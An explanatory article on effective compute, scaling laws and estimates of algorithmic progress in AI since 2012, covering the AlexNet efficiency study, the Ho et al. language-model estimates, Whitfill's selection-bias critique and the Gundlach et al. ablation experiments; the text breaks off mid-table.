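# Effective compute: how much AI progress since 2017 was needed to reach the capabilities of 2025

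## What effective compute measures, with AlexNet as the first example

Effective compute is the amount of calculation used to train an AI model, multiplied by a factor for the quality of the methods. A small training run with good methods can therefore count for as much as a large run with poor ones. Researchers use effective compute to compare improvements in algorithms, data and chips on a common scale, and forecasters use it to project what later models will be able to do.

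The same scale can also be used backwards, to estimate what it would have taken to have one of the best AI models of 2025 earlier. Those models could do things that no model of 2017 came near, and their developers had more money, faster chips and eight more years of research. The estimate depends on how much each of these contributed, and comparing them takes a few definitions.

### Training compute, loss and scaling laws

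A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP in its training run. Chip makers quote speed in FLOP per second, which is a rate rather than a total.

Language models learn by predicting text. Developers cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it, using a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted the operations for the Transformer, the network design from 2017 that nearly all later language models use. A prediction takes about two FLOP per parameter for every token, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Hence the usual rule:

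training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) presented Chinchilla. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The rule gives a training compute of about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

When a developer does not publish these numbers, outsiders can estimate training compute from the chips used and how long they ran. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) used both methods for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Counting operations gives 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Two graphics chips running for five and a half days, at an assumed third of their rated speed, give about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The two results are closer than the chip-based method guarantees, since OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three.

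Loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training. It is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a loss of about 2.3.

A scaling law is a curve of loss against the resources that went into training, here compute. In the basic form that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out, it reads

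L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

where C is training compute, L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to results. Subtract the floor, put both axes on a logarithmic scale, and the curve becomes a straight line with slope −α. The slopes are shallow. Kaplan and colleagues, who fitted a version without a floor, found an exponent of about 0.05 for compute, which means that ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. Slopes also differ from one setting to another, so a scaling law is a description of the range in which someone measured it, and extending the line further is a bet.

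### The compute-equivalent gain

When two training methods are compared by their scaling curves, the better method's curve lies further to the left because it reaches any given loss with less compute. The compute-equivalent gain is how many times more training compute the older method needs to match the newer one at a stated level of performance. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for improvements that come after the main training, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. The gain is C′/C, where C is the compute used to train a model that then receives the improvement, and C′ is the estimated compute that a model without the improvement would need to perform as well. Both models have to make the best use of their compute, or the ratio will partly reflect how poorly the weaker one was trained.

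A newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, defines effective compute as the training compute multiplied by the gain.

Some made-up numbers show how this works. Suppose the older method has an exponent of 0.1 and the newer one has the same exponent but needs a tenth of the compute. Their losses, after subtracting the floor, are:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Older method | Newer method |
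|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 10²¹ | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 10²² | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 10²³ | 0.50 | 0.40 |

A run of 10²² FLOP with the newer method reaches a loss of 0.50. The older method needs 10²³ FLOP to reach the same loss, so the gain is 10. With the older method as the reference, the run has an effective compute of 10²³ FLOP. The gain is also 10 at every other loss in the table, because the two lines are parallel.

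Now let the slopes differ. Write the older method's loss above the floor as A × C^(−α) and the newer one's as B × C^(−β). Set the two equal, solve for the newer method's compute, and divide it into the older method's compute C:

gain = (A/B)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

C drops out only when α equals β. Otherwise the gain changes with the amount of compute, so there is no single multiplier. With exponents of 0.1 and 0.125, for example, a gain of 10 at 10²⁰ FLOP becomes a gain of 100 at 10²⁵. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the gain as a function of compute, and a multiplier as the value of that function at one chosen point. Its experiments found such a difference in slope between the Transformer and the LSTM, the older network design that the Transformer replaced. If the older method stops improving before it reaches the target,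 the gain is undefined. Many estimates still assume parallel lines. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does so in its main analysis and leaves direct measurement of changing slopes to future work.

The measured gain also depends on the test. To make InstructGPT, OpenAI trained a language model further to follow people's instructions. Davidson and colleagues put the gain from this training at a factor of more than 3,900 on following instructions, but they found no gain on many other language tests.

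### Spending, chips and software

Training compute is the money spent on a run multiplied by the number of FLOP that a dollar buys. Effective compute therefore has three factors:

effective compute = spending × hardware price-performance × compute-equivalent gain

Growth in the last factor is software progress. The term covers everything that lowers the training compute needed for a given capability, including better data and training recipes. Many papers call all of this algorithmic progress.

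The first two factors are fairly easy to observe. According to the November 2026 version of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the cost of training frontier models has grown 3.5-fold a year, and the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying these gives 5.2-fold annual growth, close to the 5-fold annual growth that Epoch AI finds in training compute since 2020. The agreement is only rough because the periods do not quite match. Over a longer period, Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* finds that Nvidia's GB300 has about 200 times the performance of the 2016 P100 at about 5.5 times the inflation-adjusted price, or 37 times the performance per dollar. These figures come from specification sheets and account for numerical precision as well as the number of operations. The ratio in a real training run can be quite different.

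Software progress is much harder to estimate. The Epoch AI newsletter post collects estimates with error bars that run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The post's own best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 50-fold. Over eight years, 2-fold a year compounds to 256-fold and 10-fold a year to 100 million-fold, so an uncertainty that looks tolerable for a single year outweighs everything else in a question about 2017.

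The split can also lead to double counting. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, imagines a company that trains at 60% of its chips' rated speed. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the figure drops to 40%. Its engineers then bring it back to 60%, a 1.5-fold improvement. But anyone who counts the new chips at 60% has already included that gain, and multiplying by 1.5 for better software would count it again.

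### Three ways to have had a model sooner

"What would a 2025 model have taken in 2017?" can mean at least three things, and people often slide from one to another.

One way to measure this progress is by how much compute the methods of 2017 would need to match a model of 2025. That amount is the 2025 model's training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain at its level of capability. In the example above, the older method would need 10²³ FLOP to match the newer method's run of 10²² FLOP.

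Another is to run the methods of 2025 on the hardware of 2017. The FLOP count stays the same, but each FLOP costs more, and it is harder to find and connect enough chips. If the 10²² FLOP run used GB300s, and if the 37-fold ratio held in practice, the same run on P100s would cost 37 times as much. Old methods on old chips would cost 370 times as much as the GB300 run, so it matters to specify whether the methods or the chips have changed.

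Researchers have run both of these swaps with SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes a "time leap challenge" in which Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran solvers from 2019 on machines from around 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on machines from 2019. The two combinations solved a similar number of problems, so two decades of software progress had helped about as much as two decades of hardware progress. Researchers can't test language models this cleanly. Matching a 2025 model with 2017 methods could take far more compute than anyone has, so they have to extend a scaling law instead.

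The remaining possibility is that people work out the methods earlier, without anyone carrying them back in time. Effective compute doesn't measure how many years earlier that could have happened. A tenfold gain might come from an idea that someone could have had a decade before, or from one that needed a great deal of prior work.

Some ideas did not need much computing power. OpenAI's list of notable results from modest amounts of compute includes the paper that introduced the Transformer, which used about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, some 16 times as much as AlexNet. Other ideas would probably have been harder to discover earlier. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models to show that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Gundlach and colleagues note that an improvement that helps mainly at large scale may look modest in a small experiment,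 so a researcher with the compute available in 2017 could have tried it and moved on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the possibility that researchers developed methods suited to large runs because compute was growing, and would have found different methods if it had stayed fixed.

### AlexNet, 2012 to 2019

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), a paper from OpenAI, was an early measurement of software progress in machine learning, and several later ones followed its approach. It studied image classification, starting from AlexNet, the network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. Researchers at the time usually reported progress as record accuracy, regardless of the compute used. Hernandez and Brown held accuracy fixed and measured how far the compute needed to reach it had fallen, much as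 computer scientists compare methods for sorting a list.

The target was AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs: 79.1% "top-5", meaning that the correct label is among the network's five best guesses. Hernandez and Brown took mostly public re-implementations of later networks, trained them on the same 1.28 million images, and noted how many passes through the images each one needed before it matched AlexNet. Multiplying the passes by the number of images and by the FLOP per image gives the compute. The gain over AlexNet splits into needing fewer passes and spending less on each pass:

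| Network | Gain from fewer passes | Gain from cheaper passes | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 (2017) | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 (2017) | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 (2019) | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet used more than twice as much compute as AlexNet on each pass but less in total, because it needed far fewer passes. By 2019, EfficientNet needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months.

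Hernandez and Brown compared this with Moore's law, which would have made the same training 11 times cheaper over the seven years. *AI and efficiency*, OpenAI's summary of the study, defines "Moore's law" as the historical rule that the computation a dollar buys doubles every two years. The comparison therefore doesn't use actual chip prices from 2012 to 2019.

The 44-fold gain is sensitive to how it was measured. AlexNet needed all 90 of its training passes to reach 79.1% accuracy, but it had reached 78.8% after 62. Had its developers stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that sets how strongly a network adjusts itself at each step, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four with no meaningful effect on final accuracy. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* later criticized the approach as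 sensitive to the exact benchmark and threshold. However, a rougher check at the higher accuracy of ResNet-50, a later network, gave a halving time of 17 months, almost the same as at AlexNet's accuracy.

Efficiency improved at different rates on other tasks. In English-to-French translation, the Transformer matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute. The factor of 44 excludes gains from better data, because every image network in the comparison was trained on the same photographs. A comparison of 2017 with 2025 has to include those gains.

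Entrants in a public contest cut the cost of training a network to ResNet-50's accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. The compute needed for that accuracy fell only about tenfold between ResNet and EfficientNet. The drop in cost also reflects better chips, fuller use of them and cheaper cloud services.

Hernandez and Brown then used their result to estimate effective compute. They first considered defining it by what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a large amount of compute, but dropped this because nobody can observe the answer. The nearest substitute, they wrote, would be to have clever physicists and mathematicians work without access to modern results, at great expense. They settled on the cost of "scaling up" the models of 2012 to current capabilities, with more compute, more parameters, more data and some tuning, but "nothing more clever than that". This definition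 leaves out human ingenuity, so researchers can at least try to estimate the answer by extrapolating a curve.

They estimated that effective compute, by this definition, grew 7.5 million-fold for the largest experiments between 2012 and 2018. This figure multiplies the 300,000-fold growth in training compute from OpenAI's earlier analysis by the 25-fold efficiency gain of ShuffleNet, the most efficient network by 2018. Moore's law accounts for only about an 8-fold increase in training compute. The rest came from spending more money and running more chips in parallel.

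Hernandez and Brown called this multiplication more speculative than the rest of their paper. Its weak point is that they measured the 25 at AlexNet's accuracy, the bottom of the range, while their definition requires the gain at the top, at the capabilities of 2018. The two gains are equal only if the curves are parallel, and they suspected that 25 was too low. A gain at AlexNet's level doesn't measure what it took to make a capability possible in the first place. They guessed that merely enlarging an early game-playing network until it could play Go at the level of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo might have taken 1,000 times the compute or more. They proposed fitting scaling laws to the older methods to estimate the compute needed for training runs too expensive to carry out.

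## Language models from 2012 to 2023: estimating the gain from published results

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) found that Hernandez and Brown's result depends on the accuracy chosen as the target. Choosing a hard target instead of an easy one could change the estimated pace of progress by a factor of about ten, because an old network may need an enormous amount of compute to match a recent record.

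Erdil and Besiroglu therefore collected published results for many image classifiers, without choosing a target accuracy. They fitted one equation that predicts a network's accuracy from its training compute, the number of training images and the year it came out. The year stands in for better methods. In their fit, a year of progress raised effective compute about as much as multiplying the hardware budget by 2.8. Their headline estimate is slightly slower, with the compute needed for a given accuracy halving every nine months (95% confidence interval 4 to 25 months).

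### The equation

Ho and colleagues took the same approach to language models. They covered only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. They gathered more than 400 models from about 200 papers, all tested on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, or on Penn Treebank, an older standard collection of English text. The papers report perplexity, whose logarithm is the loss. For 231 models, they also had the publication date, number of parameters and training data size they needed. They used at most three models from any one paper in the main analysis, and they left out models trained on a larger model's outputs.

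Their starting point was the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted for Chinchilla, which has separate terms for the size of the model and the amount of data. They added the passage of time:

L = E + A / (N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)))^α + B / (D × e^(b(Y − Y₀)))^β

- L is the loss on the test text, and E is the floor that no model can get below.
- N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data.
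- A and B set how much loss comes from having too small a model or too little data.
- α and β set how quickly those two losses shrink as N and D grow.
- Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year.
- a and b are the yearly rates at which better methods make parameters and data more effective.

A model from year Y therefore counts as having e^(a(Y − Y₀)) times its actual number of parameters and e^(b(Y − Y₀)) times its actual amount of data. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the compute-equivalent gain over the reference year is the product of these two factors, e^((a + b)(Y − Y₀)). The compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2 / (a + b) years.

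Ho and colleagues dropped E because they could not estimate it reliably from their data, and they gave each benchmark its own A and B. Fitting the equation gives each term's exponent and yearly decline, and dividing the decline by the exponent gives a or b. In the final version of the paper, the logarithm of the data term falls by 0.038 a year and the term's exponent is 0.030, so b is about 1.27. The same calculation for the other term gives an a of about −0.01. Together, a and b imply a 3.5-fold gain each year, which means the compute needed for a given performance halves every 6.6 months.

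The estimated rate is sensitive to small changes in β because it is calculated by dividing by β, which is itself small. The 90% interval for β runs from 0.020 to 0.050. With everything else unchanged, data would have become 6.7 times as effective each year at the low end of that interval, but only about twice as effective at the high end.

There is little reason to believe the estimates' literal implication that researchers learned to use data far better and parameters no better at all. When Ho and colleagues refitted the equation to randomly resampled data, a faster yearly decline in one term usually came with a slower decline in the other. Anson Ho, one of the paper's lead authors, later wrote in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that small changes to the fitting procedure could shift most of the gain from data to parameters. He found the combined rate much more stable.

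### A halving every eight months

The paper exists in two versions, and their intervals differ a good deal. The table gives the estimated halving time in months, with 95% intervals:

| | First version (March 2024) | Conference version (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred equation | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (2.4 to 14.8) |
| Several equations pooled | 7.8 (1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 (0.9 to 24.6) |

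Both versions of the paper by Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, a gain of roughly three times per year. The first version gave an interval of 5 to 14 months, or 1.8 to 5.3 times per year. The conference version gives 2 to 22 months, or 1.5 to 64 times per year.

New data explain only part of this. Ho and colleagues rechecked their data and corrected errors, but they also pooled a more varied set of equations. The interval in the summary used to come from the preferred equation alone and now comes from the pool. The newer interval is a 90% interval, although Epoch AI lists it as a 95% interval in a later table. The true 95% interval reaches 0.9 months at the fast end, equivalent to a gain of about 10,000 times per year. Ho and colleagues say they are skeptical of such fast rates and report them for transparency.

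Compounding makes this uncertainty enormous. At one halving every 7.5 months, the nine years from 2014 to 2023 contain 14.4 halvings. This gives the paper's best-known figure, that better pretraining methods were equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute. The count starts in 2014 because the earliest model with known training compute dates from that year. The two ends of the pooled 90% interval would give 28-fold and about 10¹⁹-fold increases. The 22,000-fold figure also doesn't describe any actual pair of models. Ho and colleagues found no gain of even 10,000-fold in their data, and had little reason to expect one, because nobody in 2014 was training language models with huge amounts of compute. Gundlach and colleagues later tried to reproduce the figure by experiment.

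If the pace was steady, an 8-month halving time gives nine halvings from 2017 to 2023, a 512-fold gain. Ho and colleagues tested whether the pace changed by fitting separate rates before and after a cutoff year. Progress looked much faster after the start of 2017 than before it, but cutoffs in other years showed only slight differences. They concluded that there was no strong evidence of a speedup, but that they had too little data to rule out a modest one.

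### How much came from scale

Over the same nine years, physical training compute grew around a million-fold, according to Ho and colleagues. Multiplying this by 22,000 gives 22 billion-fold growth in effective compute, about 58% of which, on a logarithmic scale, came from physical compute. The million-fold figure is rough, since the paper's stated doubling time of about six months would give only 260,000-fold growth, and a chart in the conference version shows 17 million-fold. Physical compute's share is between 55% and 62% with any of these figures.

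They also estimated how much each factor had lowered perplexity between particular pairs of models. If a new model is both larger and better designed, the improvement from making it larger depends on whether the design has already changed. They therefore used Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the changes could happen. By this measure, more parameters and data account for 60–95% of the improvement and better methods for 5–40%.

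The share of the credit that goes to better methods depends heavily on which two models are compared. It is 44% between a 2012 recurrent network, which reads text one token at a time, and a 2016 LSTM, 24% between the same 2012 network and GPT-3, a far larger OpenAI model, and 7% between a 2018 Transformer and GPT-3. Ho and colleagues saw no sign that methods had started improving more slowly, so they think the share fell mainly because developers were expanding compute so quickly. If so, a low share for methods partly reflects how much money companies spent.

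The Transformer was the largest single improvement they estimated. They allowed the loss in their equation to differ by a fixed proportion for Transformers, and found that it was 5.4% lower. Loss falls so slowly with compute that, for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, this small reduction is equivalent to using 9.6 times the compute, with a 90% interval from 4.3 to 34.5. That is about two years of progress at the average rate. Hoffmann and colleagues' better balance between parameters and data was equivalent to only 1.25 to 1.6 times the compute, depending on the size of the run. In their first version, Ho and colleagues had estimated this gain at 2 to 4 times.

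### Choices that change the answer

One such choice is how to count training data. Ho and colleagues counted each token once, however many times the model went through it. Counting every pass shortened the preferred equation's halving time from 6.1 months to 3.0, which raised the yearly gain from about 4-fold to 16-fold. When they also assumed a single pass wherever a paper did not report the number, the halving time fell to 1.7 months and the gain was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. They had good reason to prefer the original count, since some papers report 100 to 1,000 passes and a model learns less from each successive one. Allowing for these diminishing returns gave a halving time of 3.4 or 5.8 months, depending on how they treated papers that did not report the number of passes.

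The tests are not quite uniform either. According to Ho and colleagues, a year of progress lowers perplexity by around 10%. They cite a copy of GPT-3 whose perplexity on WikiText fell from 8.27 to 5.59 when its developers added Wikipedia and other high-quality text to a training set of fixed size. That drop equals more than three years of average progress, but it came from a change in data that suited the test. The equation attributes any such gain to better methods. Ho and colleagues argue that this would affect only a few models in their collection, and they got a similar halving time, 5.7 months, when they kept only models trained on the benchmark's own training text.

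A cruder check gives a slower rate of progress. Between 2019 and 2023, the compute that researchers used to match the perplexity of Megatron-LM, a large Transformer, halved every 11.7 months. For ALiBi, a later model, the halving time was 16.6 months. These are gains of 2.0 and 1.7 times per year, well below the headline estimate but within its interval. Each estimate is based on a handful of models, and Ho and colleagues put little weight on them.

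### Separating time from compute

A deeper difficulty is separating the effect of compute from that of better methods, because newer language models were usually both larger and better designed. If every model used exactly four times as much compute as every model of the year before, and loss fell by 5% a year, then explanations based on compute alone, better methods alone, or any mixture of the two would all fit the data perfectly.

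Only differences between models of the same year can show how much of the improvement came from compute. If the larger models of 2020 did much better than the smaller ones, compute has a strong effect, and its growth explains most of the improvement from year to year. If they did only slightly better, most of that improvement must have come from something else, and the equation attributes it to methods.

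The published results include large and small models from the same years, but they don't settle whether a single multiplier is the right way to describe the gain from better methods. Ho and colleagues also tried equations in which the exponents change over time, so that better methods help more at larger scale. These equations were about as accurate as the preferred one at predicting results left out of the fit. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some of the apparent trend over time is due to the growth of compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tested whether the effect of compute on scores changed over time, using MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The estimated effect was larger in every later period than in the first, but none of the differences was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence either way.

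### Whitfill's critique

Comparing models from the same year works only if the larger and smaller ones used equally good methods. The equation assumes they did, because a and b depend only on the date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that, taken literally, this assumption means the AI companies Anthropic and xAI and every university laboratory had equally good methods in 2025.

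Random differences between laboratories would only add noise. The trouble comes when the quality of a laboratory's methods affects how much data or compute it decides to use. Here is an invented case with two laboratories, in which methods become exactly twice as good each year:

| Year | Laboratory | Training tokens (billions) | Quality of methods | Effective tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
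| 1 | A | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| 1 | B | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | A | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | B | 100 | 2 | 200 |

An analyst can look up the tokens and the loss, but not the quality of the methods. In each year, laboratory B has ten times the data of laboratory A but only twice the effective data, so its loss is only a little lower. The analyst concludes that this small improvement takes ten times the data. From one year to the next, each laboratory makes the same small improvement with no extra data, so the analyst concludes that a year of better methods is worth ten times the data, when it is really worth twice the data. The equation fits all four results perfectly, so the analyst could not detect the mistake from the fit.

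If the better laboratory also had more data, the error would be in the opposite direction. If A had the 100 billion tokens and B had the 10 billion, the same analyst would estimate a gain of 1.5 times per year.

Whitfill proved the general version of this under mild conditions and argued that the error could plausibly go in either direction. Published estimates would be too low if the companies with the most data also have the best engineers, and too high if companies with better methods gather less data because they are already ahead. In simulations with the real dates and data sizes from the study, a true rate of 45% a year came out as 16.5% when quality and data size had a correlation of 0.5, and as 93% when the correlation was −0.5. These numbers depend on how much laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

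Whitfill compared exponents for a hint of the bias's actual direction. Experiments in the style of Hoffmann and colleagues, which avoid this bias by holding the methods fixed, give a β of about 0.37. The first version of the study by Ho and colleagues has 0.04. The rate of progress is the yearly decline divided by β, so using the experimental value would make the estimated rate about nine times lower.

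Here, "nine times slower" means that the growth rate is nine times lower. A halving time of 8 months becomes six years, and a threefold gain per year becomes 12% per year. The 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023 becomes threefold. The compute needed to reach a given loss would have halved once from 2017 to 2023, instead of nine times.

Whitfill called the factor of nine very much a first pass, and an error that large looks unlikely. Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents describe the loss above a floor, while the preferred equation has no floor, and the same curve can have very different exponents in the two forms. The fitted equation implies an exponent for compute close to the 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues found in experiments with fixed methods and no floor. Ho and colleagues also point out that most of their models lie in a range of compute where the Kaplan and Hoffmann curves have similar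 slopes. These points don't show that all laboratories were equally good, however, and a smaller bias in either direction would be hard to detect.

### The response

Whitfill also found an error in the study's code. According to Epoch AI, correcting it did not change the numbers much. The selection problem was more serious. Ho conceded in the same post that the assumption of equal laboratories is clearly false, and called the critique "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

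He still thinks that software progress is several-fold per year, because different approaches, including estimates from benchmark scores, all find rapid progress, and he doubts that this is a coincidence. The agreement is some evidence, but most of those estimates also come from models that companies chose to build, at sizes they chose. Whitfill says that the critique applies to almost all such estimates, so they could all be wrong in the same direction.

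One way around the problem would be to find an event that changed how much compute laboratories used without affecting the quality of their methods, perhaps a chip shortage that hit only some of them. The more direct way is to run experiments, which the two sides of this dispute later argued for together. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) wrote that nobody can control which methods or data went into the models in published results, whereas an experimenter can change one thing at a time. They also acknowledged that testing whether a method works at the scale of the largest models takes a training run of that size.

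## From LSTMs to Transformers: experiments on where the gains came from

The language models GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 were released almost six years apart, but their designs are fairly similar. Epoch AI points out that this is hard to reconcile with its own best guess of 10-fold software progress a year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3's methods should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, and its few changes to the Transformer hardly seem enough to explain such a large gain.

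To find out where the gains came from, Gundlach and colleagues put older components back into a small modern language model and measured how much more compute it then needed. The newer components accounted for less than a 10-fold gain, whereas Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain from published results. Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of different sizes and found that the gain from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer grows with training compute. Most of the gain they can account for comes from extending that trend to much larger training runs.

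### The two designs

An LSTM ("long short-term memory") reads a passage one token at a time and updates a running memory, a fixed-length list of numbers, after each token. Learned "gates" control how much of the old memory it keeps. The model can use information from earlier in the passage only if that memory still contains it.

A Transformer can use information from earlier text directly. Its central operation, self-attention, compares each token with the earlier ones and draws more information from those that matter most for the prediction. A Transformer can also process all the tokens of a training passage at once, whereas an LSTM must process them one at a time. This lets a Transformer make better use of chips that do many calculations in parallel. The compute-equivalent gain excludes that advantage because it is based on the number of operations rather than training time.

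### Removing one improvement at a time

Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations. They trained a small Transformer with the usual features of current models on C4, a large collection of web text. Then they swapped one component for an alternative, retrained the model, and compared how much compute the two versions needed to reach the same loss.

The optimizer, the rule for turning prediction errors into parameter adjustments, made one of the larger differences. AdamW, a standard choice for language models, was 1.67 times as efficient as the older stochastic gradient descent. Normalization keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range, and applying it before each layer's main calculation instead of after made training 87% more efficient. New ways of representing word order brought only small gains. Different schedules for shrinking the parameter adjustments during training changed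 efficiency by less than 5%.

The gains also overlap. If two changes both make training more stable, for example, the second may have little left to fix. Multiplying the separately measured gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, predicts that the modern Transformer is 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the two directly, they found a 7.9-fold gain using curves fitted to many runs and a 5.9-fold gain using individual runs. Multiplying the gains from separate papers is therefore likely to overestimate progress.

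Some improvements were too hard to test with such small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other research. They used 1.68-fold for better tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) and up to 3-fold for better data, and considered both figures highly uncertain. They allowed 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many sub-networks ("experts") for each token. Such a model can have many more parameters without needing more calculation per token. Multiplying these three figures by 7.9 gives about 80, and 22,000 is still roughly 280 times larger.

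### A gain that grows with compute

The missing factor could be hiding at larger scale. To find out, Gundlach and colleagues trained three kinds of model at a range of sizes:

- The LSTM has a single layer and follows strong practice from before the Transformer. Its sizes run from 1.6 million to 20.5 million parameters.
- The "Retro Transformer" approximates an early Transformer. It is the modern one with four components reverted: the activation function (a simple formula inside each layer), normalization, the representation of word order and the learning schedule.
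- The "Modern Transformer" has the current version of all four. The Transformers have between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters.

They tuned the learning rates for each kind with equal effort. They then subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 from the losses and fitted a power law to the best results at each amount of compute, starting from 10¹⁶ FLOP. The two Transformers had nearly the same slope, and so did Transformers trained with the two optimizers, so those improvements act as fixed multipliers on compute. The LSTM's curve was clearly shallower.

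The earlier formula for two methods with different slopes therefore applies, with A and α describing the LSTM's curve and B and β the Transformer's:

gain = (A/B)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

Since β is larger than α, the gain grows with compute, without any new invention.

C in this formula is the LSTM's compute. Historical comparisons usually begin with a Transformer whose compute is known, and ask how much an LSTM would have needed. Written in terms of the Transformer's compute, C′, the same gain is

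gain = (A/B)^(1/α) × C′^(β/α − 1)

Both versions give the same answer for the same pair of runs, but the exponents differ. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.125, multiplying the LSTM's compute by ten raises the gain by 58%, while multiplying the Transformer's compute by ten raises it by 78%. Gundlach and colleagues use the Transformer's compute for the historical totals they report.

The fitted curves show the gap widening as loss falls. The Transformer is 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loss of 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as efficient at 2.5 above it. For two power laws, the gain is proportional to the loss above the floor raised to the power −(1/α − 1/β), and these two points imply that 1/α − 1/β is about 4.2. Each further 10% reduction in the loss above the floor therefore multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 1.6.

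Extending the curves to the compute that developers used in 2017 gives a 77-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues note that this is slightly above a 60-fold estimate they take from Ho and colleagues. But Ho and colleagues calculated a far lower gain, 9.6-fold, for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, so the two methods' estimates for the Transformer don't really match.

### Parameters or data

A second change that also depends on scale is in how developers divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more training text. This choice is separate from the design of the network.

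Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, the model should have about 5.4 times the parameters and train on only 1.9 times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained Chinchilla, found that parameters and text should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. Later researchers traced the difference to the experiments by Kaplan and colleagues, who used small models, left the parameters that turn tokens into numbers out of their parameter counts, and used a warm-up period of the same length for every run.

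Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of following the older advice. They took a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted as the truth:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. They put Kaplan and colleagues' choices of N and D into it, and worked out how little compute a better-divided run would need for the same loss. Some results of that calculation are:

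| Training compute (FLOP) | Kaplan: parameters and tokens | Chinchilla: parameters and tokens | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 270 million, 6.2 billion | 230 million, 7.3 billion | 1.0 |
| 10²¹ | 7.7 billion, 22 billion | 1.8 billion, 91 billion | 1.8 |
| 10²³ | 220 billion, 75 billion | 15 billion, 1.1 trillion | 7.3 |

At 10²³ FLOP, the older rule produces a very large model trained on too little text, with a loss of 0.43 above the floor. The newer rule reaches the same loss with about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP. At 10¹⁹ FLOP the two rules give nearly the same result, so experiments at that scale would not have revealed the older rule's error. At smaller scales the gain rises again, to a factor of about 2.6 at 10¹⁶ FLOP, because the older rule makes models too small there.

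The formula recommends even more text per parameter than Chinchilla used, though this makes little difference to the gain. A bigger doubt is whether developers followed the older rule, because nobody knows how the developers of many early models chose the models' sizes. The calculation therefore gives the gain that the correction could have produced, which may be larger than the gain in practice.

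### The total for 2012 to 2023

To compare their results with an estimate based on dates, Gundlach and colleagues had to turn years into amounts of compute. They used the trend among notable AI models, whose training compute grew 4.1-fold a year. The trend reaches 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in 2023, and at that point the fitted curves and the literature estimates give these gains:

| Change | First version | Revised version |
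|---|---|---|
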